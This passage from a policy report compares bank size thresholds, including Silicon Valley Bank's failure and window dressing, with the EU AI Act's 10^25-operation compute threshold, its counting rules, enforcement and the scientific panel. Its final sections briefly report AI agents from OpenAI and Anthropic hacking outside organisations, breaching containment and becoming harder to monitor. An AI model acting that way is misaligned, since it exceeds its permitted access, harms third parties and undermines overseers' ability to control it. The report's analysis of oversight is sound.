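Two of these duties, the full liquidity requirement and the deduction of bond losses, applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, not to every bank above the $50 billion threshold. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020.

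### Silicon Valley Bank grows past $100 billion

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. At the end of 2018 it had about $57 billion in assets, slightly more than the old threshold, which Congress had just raised. Start-ups then deposited the large sums they were raising from investors, and the bank's assets grew to $71 billion by the end of 2019 and $211 billion by the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* puts its growth over those three years at 271%, compared with 29% for the banking industry. The bank still had about $212 billion when it failed.

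A bank entered Category IV only when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. An average lags behind a fast-growing bank. For example, a bank that reports $70 billion, $90 billion, $110 billion and $130 billion in successive quarters has an average of $100 billion when it already holds $130 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's average crossed the threshold in June 2021, and transition periods then delayed most of the new duties further:

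- January 2022: annual capital planning
- July 2022: stricter management of liquidity, including the bank's own stress tests
- October 2023: a reduced version of the 30-day liquidity requirement
- 2024: the first stress test run by the Fed

The last delay combined two waiting periods. A bank that crossed $100 billion in assets by September 30 had to comply with the stress-test rules from January 1 of the second year afterwards, which for Silicon Valley Bank was 2023. But the Fed tested Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so the bank's first test was not due until 2024.

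About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed it on the morning of March 10.

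The government then guaranteed the uninsured deposits because it feared runs on other banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* attributes the wider danger to the risk of such runs, since few other firms depended on the bank directly. The bank's failure threatened the financial system even though the bank was $38 billion below the threshold for automatic coverage.

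### Managers, supervisors and thresholds

In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve listed the bank's managers first among the causes. They had removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. From July 2022 the bank also repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests.

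The review also criticized the Fed's supervisors. They rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement but had not delivered it when the bank closed.

The review mostly criticises the thresholds for causing delay. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which by its own account delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. About eight people supervised the bank before it entered the programme in 2021, and 20 afterwards. The new team also inherited the bank's good ratings and hesitated to lower them so soon.

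A discretionary power adds little protection if officials are under pressure not to use it. The Fed could apply stricter rules to any bank with more than $100 billion in assets, much as a regulator with designation powers can act on an AI model below a compute threshold. But supervisors did not want to seem to impose large-bank standards early, because the Fed's leadership was trying to reduce the burden on banks.

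Critics of the review reject its account of the 2018 law. The Virginia Bankers Association, a trade group, argued that interest-rate risk, rapid growth and concentration caused the failure, and that the law addressed none of them. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, put more weight on inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases. The Fed's review itself says that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

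The review's figures support that concession. Under the full 30-day liquidity requirement, a bank must hold easily sold assets worth at least 100% of the cash it would expect to lose in a month-long crisis. Fed staff estimate that Silicon Valley Bank's ratio was 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, when it was about $14 billion short. It would have passed the reduced version of the requirement in every month of the year before it failed. The February figures imply an expected outflow of about $80 billion over 30 days, but the bank faced withdrawals of about $140 billion in two days. Full compliance therefore would not have covered the run, though it might have prevented it if holding more cash had let the bank avoid the bond sale that alarmed its depositors.

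The old capital rules would have made less difference. They would have required the bank to deduct losses on bonds available for sale, which would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the required 7%. Neither set of rules deducted losses on bonds that a bank planned to hold until they matured, and such bonds made up 78% of Silicon Valley Bank's securities. Annual stress tests would have brought more scrutiny, but the Fed's scenarios in those years assumed a recession with low interest rates, while the bank was hurt by rising rates.

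The old rules would also have caught the bank partly by luck, since the foreign exposure that would have triggered the full liquidity requirement had little to do with its collapse. This supports having several alternative triggers, but gives little support for a $50 billion threshold. The higher thresholds probably made the failure somewhat more likely by delaying scrutiny, but the managers' decisions and the supervisors' slowness mattered more.

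### Banks that stay just below a threshold

The Fed's review adds that Silicon Valley Bank might have limited its growth or foreign exposure if the old rules had still applied. Other banks did respond to the Dodd-Frank thresholds in this way. There is not yet similar evidence of bunching for AI.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used bunching to estimate what regulation costs banks. It compared the distribution of bank sizes around $10 billion and $50 billion before and after the 2010 act, based on 19 years of the reports that banks file with regulators. Bunching would appear as a surplus of banks just below each threshold and a gap just above it.

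The width of the gap gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose banks earn 1% of their assets in profit each year, and banks that would otherwise have grown to as much as $10.5 billion stay at $10 billion. The largest of them gives up $500 million in assets, or $5 million a year in profit. If a bank that would grow slightly larger chooses to cross the threshold, the duties must cost about $5 million a year. (These figures are invented, and the real model is more elaborate.) Alvero and colleagues found that the costs were substantial, but significantly lower than banks reported. Regulators who set a threshold by asking companies about their costs will therefore tend to set it too high.

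Bunching also affects lending. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks slightly below a threshold increased their assets and lending more slowly. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, examined the years 2016 to 2023 and found less bunching below $50 billion under the new framework, which replaced one large step with several smaller ones. Because the framework also removed the $50 billion threshold, the result mainly confirms that banks had been avoiding it, and is weaker evidence that smaller steps prevent bunching.

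Some companies avoid a threshold by working with partners that fall below it. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets face a cap on the fees they collect from shops when customers pay by debit card. Financial technology companies therefore issue cards through smaller banks, which can charge more, and share the revenue. The International Center for Law and Economics (2026) describes the threshold as a defining feature of that industry. A company can serve very many customers this way as long as each partner bank stays under $10 billion.

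### Scoring the largest banks on several indicators

Regulators use a more complicated metric for the world's largest banks. Since 2011 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, has scored them on about a dozen indicators in five equally weighted categories. For each indicator, the committee calculates a bank's share of the sample total. The score is the weighted average of these shares in hundredths of a percentage point, so an average share of 1% gives a score of 100. A bank that scores 130 or more is a "global systemically important bank" and must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

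The table shows an invented bank that reduces its derivatives business at the end of the year.

| Category | Examples of what it measures | Share in November | Share on December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Substitutability | Payments and safekeeping of securities | 0.5% | 0.5% |
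| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| **Score** | | **150** | **128** |

This bank would be above the threshold in November but below it on the measurement date. With $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it would avoid holding $5 billion in extra capital.

Real banks do something similar, which regulators call window dressing. The European Central Bank (2018) found that banks in the scoring system lowered their scores at year-end compared with other banks, mainly by cutting back their capital-market activities. Several EU banks have repeatedly reduced their capital requirements this way, and a few seem to have avoided designation altogether. By one estimate, the scoring rules caused about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives, or about €30 trillion in the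 face value of contracts. The estimate compares how banks changed after the rules were introduced with how less affected banks changed.

*GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by the Financial Services Forum, the lobby group for the largest American banks, found no clear pattern of this kind in US data from 2018 to 2023. It suggests that other economic forces may explain some of the year-end changes. They probably do, but the European evidence is more convincing because it uses comparisons with unaffected banks, which are designed to remove such influences. The results may also differ because American banks behave differently.

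The score depends on each bank's share of the total, so gaming by one bank also affects the others. If one bank reduces its derivatives in December, its competitors' shares rise even though their business has not changed. The ECB (2023) warned that this distorts competition as well as the measurement of risk.

The Basel Committee has proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, preferably of daily figures. A bank would then have to shrink for months to lower its score. But averaging also delays action against a bank that is growing fast, as the four-quarter average for Silicon Valley Bank showed. A regulator could avoid this delay by applying the duties when either the average or the latest figure passes the threshold.

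More indicators would not necessarily have caught Silicon Valley Bank. Its score would have been far below 130 because it was small by global standards and did most of its business in the United States. The score also leaves out the uninsured share of deposits.

### Indexing bank thresholds to economic growth

A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise and the economy grows, as will the revenue thresholds in American laws on AI developers. The $10 billion threshold for debit-card fees covered about 80 institutions when Congress enacted it and now covers about 130, according to the International Center for Law and Economics. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that small, low-risk banks were crossing thresholds merely by growing with the economy (Bowman 2026).

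By then several proposals to raise the thresholds were under way. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the heads of the bank regulators supported indexing them, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee reviews priorities and reforms of prudential regulators* (2025). In January 2026 Bowman suggested tying them to nominal GDP, the value of the economy's output before adjusting for inflation, and leading House Republicans introduced a bill to do so. A Senate bill followed in September, according to Williams's *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that by December the Fed was drafting a proposal to adjust the dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, and that some of those thresholds had not changed in four decades.

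A J.P. Morgan analyst quoted by Banking Dive calculated that nominal GDP had grown 49% since the end of 2018. Adjusting for this would raise the $100 billion threshold to between $140 billion and $150 billion, and the $250 billion threshold to between $350 billion and $370 billion. The analyst also thought that US Bancorp had been selling assets to delay reaching the next threshold, at $700 billion, which the same adjustment would raise to about $1 trillion.

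Indexing the thresholds would keep banks from coming under stricter rules just because the economy had grown. GDP is probably a better index than prices, because the damage from a bank's failure depends on the bank's size relative to the economy.

An indexed threshold still depends on its starting value. If Congress had indexed the original $50 billion threshold to nominal GDP in 2010, the threshold would have been about $70 billion in 2018. Congress raised it to $250 billion, so most of the increase was a decision to regulate fewer banks. Indexing the 2018 figures would keep the effect of that decision. Silicon Valley Bank would have crossed the original threshold, if indexed, in 2020, before its average assets reached $100 billion.

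Indexation also doesn't address banks that grow much faster than the economy, or the incentive to stay just below the new threshold. The Federal Reserve review treated rapid growth as a warning sign in itself and suggested a special examination for banks growing quickly towards a stricter category. Silicon Valley Bank grew by an average of 72% a year in 2020 and 2021. A rule requiring such an examination after any year of growth above 50% would have applied to it regardless of the asset threshold.

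## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes stricter duties on the most capable AI models. These duties normally apply to a model if its training used more than 10^25 operations. As in American banking law, officials can depart from the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can exempt a model above 10^25 from the stricter duties, impose them on a model below it, or change the threshold.

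The basic tier covers all "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", developers must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Under the act, a company that puts its model on the EU market is the model's "provider", even if the company is based elsewhere.

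### How a model comes under the stricter duties

The act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that qualifies one year may therefore no longer qualify two years later.

Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes 10^25 or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Companies reserve computing power for a large training run well ahead, so they usually know before the run begins whether it will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore asks providers to estimate the total before they start, and to keep tracking it if the estimate is below 10^25. The provider reports its estimate to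 two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains its method.

The stricter duties apply to an AI provider as soon as its new model qualifies, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had months or years between crossing $100 billion in assets and facing most of its new requirements.

A provider that disagrees with the presumption can send its objections with the notification. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with actual or forecast test results. The provider must supply the evidence, and must comply with the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations, so a provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one whose model is at 10^26. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because such a model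 still needs continuous safeguards. A provider whose objections succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Under the annex, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

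If a provider fails to report a model above 10^25 operations, the Commission can penalize the provider by designating the model and imposing a fine. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission judges when a change is necessary and makes it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it writes itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The maximum wait of six months is about the same as the 180 days that once delayed changes to American export limits on computers.

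### Why legislators chose 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council were still working on the law when ChatGPT appeared, and they added a chapter on these models. They agreed on the main points, including the threshold, in December 2023.

By then, very few models had reached 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly above GPT-4. Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection, was exactly at the threshold, with a reported 1.0 × 10^25. The threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so it covered GPT-4 and its closest rivals.

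The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. EU legislators set it just below the models they wanted to cover, unlike the American officials who had set export limits just above the computers they wanted to exempt.

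The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. In Recital 111, part of the act's preamble, they called it an "initial threshold" and described compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability. They wanted the Commission to adjust the number over time and add tests of capability, and suggested that later thresholds could also depend on how many people a model may affect.

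### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They draw the line as follows:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
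| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

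Synthetic data is text, images or other material that an AI model produces for training. Counting the compute used to generate it matters because developers often generate many answers to a question and train only on the best ones. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

The EU counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have. This differs from the American chip limits, which multiply speed by the number of bits. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may save money and time, but its total under EU law stays the same.

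### A developer close to the threshold

A hypothetical example shows how the counting rules work. A developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It also uses an older model with 200 billion parameters to write 2 trillion tokens of problems and solutions, and trains the new model on the best quarter of them. Some months after release, it decides to fine-tune the new model on another trillion tokens.

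Writing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, because nobody corrects the parameters afterwards.

| Activity | Calculation | Operations (× 10^24) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the older model on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 18.0 | No |
| Pre-training the new model | 6 × 10^11 × (1.4 × 10^13) | 8.4 | Yes |
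| Writing 2 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 0.8 | Yes |
| Training on the 0.5 trillion tokens kept | 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^11) | 0.3 | Yes |
| **Total at release** | | **9.5** | |
| Later fine-tuning | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 | Yes |
| **Total after fine-tuning** | | **10.1** | |

At release, the model's training computation is 5% below the threshold, so the developer has nothing to report. The fine-tuning raises the total to 1.01 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's own updates as part of the same model even after release, although the preamble refers to computation before deployment, and providers must track the total throughout. The developer must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of deciding to fine-tune, because that is when it knows the model will pass the threshold. If it had planned the fine-tuning from the start,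 it would have had to notify the Commission before pre-training.

A small change in the counting rules would put this model below the threshold. If developers could leave out discarded text, generating the data would add only 0.2 × 10^24 operations, and the total would be 9.5 × 10^24. The developer could also get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic text. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the whole 0.8 × 10^24 would then be excluded, leaving 9.3 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This is a good reason to exclude other people's data, but it is weak when the developer generated the data itself.

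The largest item in the table, the 1.8 × 10^25 operations used to train an older model, does not count toward the new model's total. The new model learns from the older one, so it gains some of the older model's ability with very few counted operations.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies train a finished model further for their own purposes. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reported that an earlier draft used fixed amounts, including a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk. When the AI Office, the part of the Commission that administers these rules, published the draft, it knew of no modification large enough to reach the systemic-risk level. The final rule sets the threshold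 relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more operations.

A third of the invented model's 1.01 × 10^25 operations is about 3.4 × 10^24. Another company would reach that only by training the model on more than 5.6 trillion tokens. The company would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens would use 0.6% of the original compute and would have no such duties.

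The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose the original developer stops at 9.5 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 3 × 10^24, slightly less than a third of the original amount. The modified model has taken 1.25 × 10^25 operations to train, but the first company's model is below the threshold and the second company does not count as a provider. The Commission could still act, because it can designate the model and the one-third figure is only indicative.

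A company that modifies a model but cannot find out or estimate the original's compute has to use a fixed threshold instead. This threshold is a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, the level the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For an original just below 10^25, the fixed threshold is almost a hundred times lower than a third of the model's actual compute. A company can therefore become a provider merely because the original developer kept its compute secret, although the resulting duties are light and cover only the modification.

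### How many models have passed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. The newest models in this count date from around mid-2025, so the current total is certainly higher. The companies include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and several Chinese developers. Few of the estimates are precise:

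| Epoch's confidence | Models | Usual basis for the estimate | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Published details of the model, its data or the hardware | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 |
| Low precision | 14 | Test scores, cost or partial hardware details | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Speculative | 10 | The model's quality and the developer's resources | o3, Veo 3 |

When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch often estimates its compute from its scores on standard tests. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the threshold. Unlike Epoch, the Commission can require providers to supply their own figures.

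Counts also differ because people count different things. Epoch's broader forecasts cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users. This restriction makes little difference among the largest models but a lot further down, as only 156 of the at least 324 models that Epoch knew of above 10^23 were notable. Researchers must also decide when a variant is a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek's R1 and its base model V3 as one, while a list of products would count them as two. Public counts omit secret models and include others only some time after training ends. A legal count would leave out any model that nobody offers in the EU and would add the compute for private synthetic data, which outsiders can rarely see.

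*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 models above the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The range is wide because investment and competition are uncertain, but even the lowest figure far exceeds the handful of companies that legislators had in mind.

### The dispute over changing the number

The Commission has acknowledged the problem since early 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach the frontier with less compute. He added that the threshold should change over time. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, but DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it.

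Pressure to change the threshold has grown since then. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 shows no change to Article 51, which still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations.

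The act's wording supports a higher number, because the threshold is supposed to identify the most advanced models and 10^25 no longer does. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is at 46 times the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, most of the known models would fall below it. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would exceed it.

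Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring only brief relief. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the compute of the largest training runs will keep growing 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. In its middle scenario, about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Commission would have to keep raising the threshold or hire enough staff to oversee hundreds of models. Regular increases would also exempt older models, which is reasonable only if society has learned to cope with them. The Commission has mentioned such adaptation as a reason the list of models may change.

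Other critics object to the metric itself. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) that compute thresholds break with a long-standing principle of EU law that rules should not favour one technical design over another. They expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as developers get better at distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), fine-tuning and small specialised models. They ask the AI Office to reconsider using compute at all. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to AI models, were among the project's supporters, though the think tank CERRE, which published the paper, says they are not responsible for its contents. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, made a similar objection and also asked how the Commission would audit the compute companies report.

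The neutrality argument is correct, but test scores and user numbers come too late to replace compute. They could still supplement it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has commissioned studies of possible criteria, including *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The auditing problem is harder to answer, because nobody outside a company can easily see how much synthetic data it generated and threw away.

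Defenders of the threshold mostly claim less for it than critics suppose. According to the review in *Beyond Training*, Erben and colleagues give the most detailed technical defence, a method for defining, measuring and updating cumulative compute. Pistillo and colleagues support thresholds as a practical device, provided that regulators also test models and monitor them after release. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute only as a first filter, which may be set too low if harmless models can be exempted quickly.

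To rebut the presumption of systemic risk under Article 52, a provider must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk. This wording suited a threshold that only a few leading models exceeded. Now that dozens of models exceed it, many of them well behind the leaders, rebuttals would have to become routine for the threshold to work as the filter its defenders describe. Raising the threshold moderately would be simpler and would fit the act's definition better. The Commission could then designate the few highly capable models that need unusually little compute. Lowering the threshold to catch those few would also bring in many ordinary models.

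### Enforcement since August 2026

The stricter duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them until August 2, 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a small developer's maximum fine could exceed its annual revenue.

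Providers can make compliance easier by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce a fine if they have. Providers that do not sign must explain how else they comply, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Nearly every model on Epoch's list falls in this group, so the number of models the Commission must oversee will jump in August 2027 even if no company trains a new one.

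The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each model on Epoch's list. If the unit did not grow, there would be three to nine models per person in 2028, based on the forecast. Not every model needs a full evaluation, but staff must still read the notifications, judge the rebuttals and look for models below the threshold that deserve designation. This shortage of staff is the most practical argument for raising the threshold.

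Stan also reported that the new powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The threshold will not settle every case, because the act's duties also depend on whether a model is on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company is still testing may meet neither condition, however much compute went into it.

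## Expert panels in EU AI law and US air quality law

A threshold can miss a dangerous model or go out of date, and it stays the same until somebody notices. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 operations, but only if it knows about the model. The AI Act therefore created a panel of independent scientists, who can warn the Commission about particular models and advise it on how to classify models in general.

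American air-pollution law has used scientists in a similar way since 1977. A small committee reviews the numerical limits on common pollutants and recommends changes. Its record is better evidence of how well such bodies work over time, because the EU's panel has existed only since June 2026.

### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The Commission appointed the panel on June 1, 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

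The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Each EU country gets one to three members if it has qualified applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The Commission's list has 49 members from those countries, one more than the minimum.

National governments pressed for these quotas, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the act, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. Zenner also wanted more panel members whose job is testing such models. The Commission did find some, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. But a formal warning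 needs the votes of more than half the panel, so specialists in one danger must persuade many colleagues from other fields.

Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past employment does not disqualify them. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Members must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

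### How a qualified alert works

The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. Under *Article 90* of the act, the panel may send one to the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" either of these:

- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51

The risk ground can apply to any general-purpose model, including one that already has the stricter duties. The Article 51 ground is about classification, and covers both a model that has passed 10^25 operations without its provider reporting it and a smaller model that is as capable as the leading ones.

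An alert must give a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as evidence its members gathered themselves. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the Commission. To send it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 of its 60 members.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. It must evaluate the alert but doesn't have to act on it. If it does act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the national governments, and three panel members advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks then start when the alert is complete.

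An alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission makes that decision itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

The panel cannot demand documents from a company directly. The member appointed to lead a task, called the "rapporteur", can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission then obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the two members assisting may read them, and only for a limited time. Most members who vote on an alert will therefore not have seen the confidential evidence for it.

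These rules also favour work that the AI Office has asked for. Members are paid only for such work, and on a literal reading only an officially appointed rapporteur can request documents. Members who investigate their own suspicions may have to work unpaid, using only public evidence.

### A hypothetical model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, 40% below the threshold, and sells it in the EU. The model learned much of its skill from the outputs of a larger model, whose training does not count towards the total. This example is invented.

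| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A university publishes tests in which the model breaks into simulated company networks as often as the leading models do |
| 10 | The Commission has appointed a rapporteur, and 20 panel members support a request for the developer's own test results |
| 24 | The AI Office approves the request, and the Commission sends it to the developer |
| 45 | The developer replies, and three panel members read the documents |
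| 60 | The panel votes 31 to 29 to send an alert, citing both grounds |
| 74 | The AI Office decides to act, informs the AI Board and asks the developer for more information |
| 110 | The Commission designates the model, and the stricter duties apply |

The law sets time limits for only two of these steps, the AI Office's decisions on days 24 and 74. The other intervals are guesses. The model stays on the market throughout, and its developer has only the basic duties. If the developer had published the model's weights, anyone could have copied them long before day 110, and a designation would not remove those copies.

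The panel could save about seven weeks by voting on day 10, based on the university's tests alone. An alert needs only a reason to suspect, and the Commission can demand the developer's documents afterwards. Voting early seems better for a model that outsiders can test. The longer route makes more sense when the public evidence is limited and the alert might otherwise fail.

### The panel's first months

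The Commission had planned to use the panel much sooner. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts until its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The AI Office expected to be able to act on those alerts from August 2025.

At that point the panel had no members. The call for applicants, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), was open until September 14, and the Commission didn't appoint anyone until the following June, so for ten of the twelve months nobody could send an alert.

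The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December 2026. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which the Commission published on November 25, describes the panel's recent work and mentions no alerts. The panel could have sent one privately. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential material, but the publication rules do not mention alerts by name.

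The panel has been useful in other ways. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about such losses of control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

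An alert would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and was using its powers. Alerts matter more when the AI Office has overlooked a danger or is reluctant to act, and the panel's public record contains no such case yet.

### The American committee on air-pollution limits

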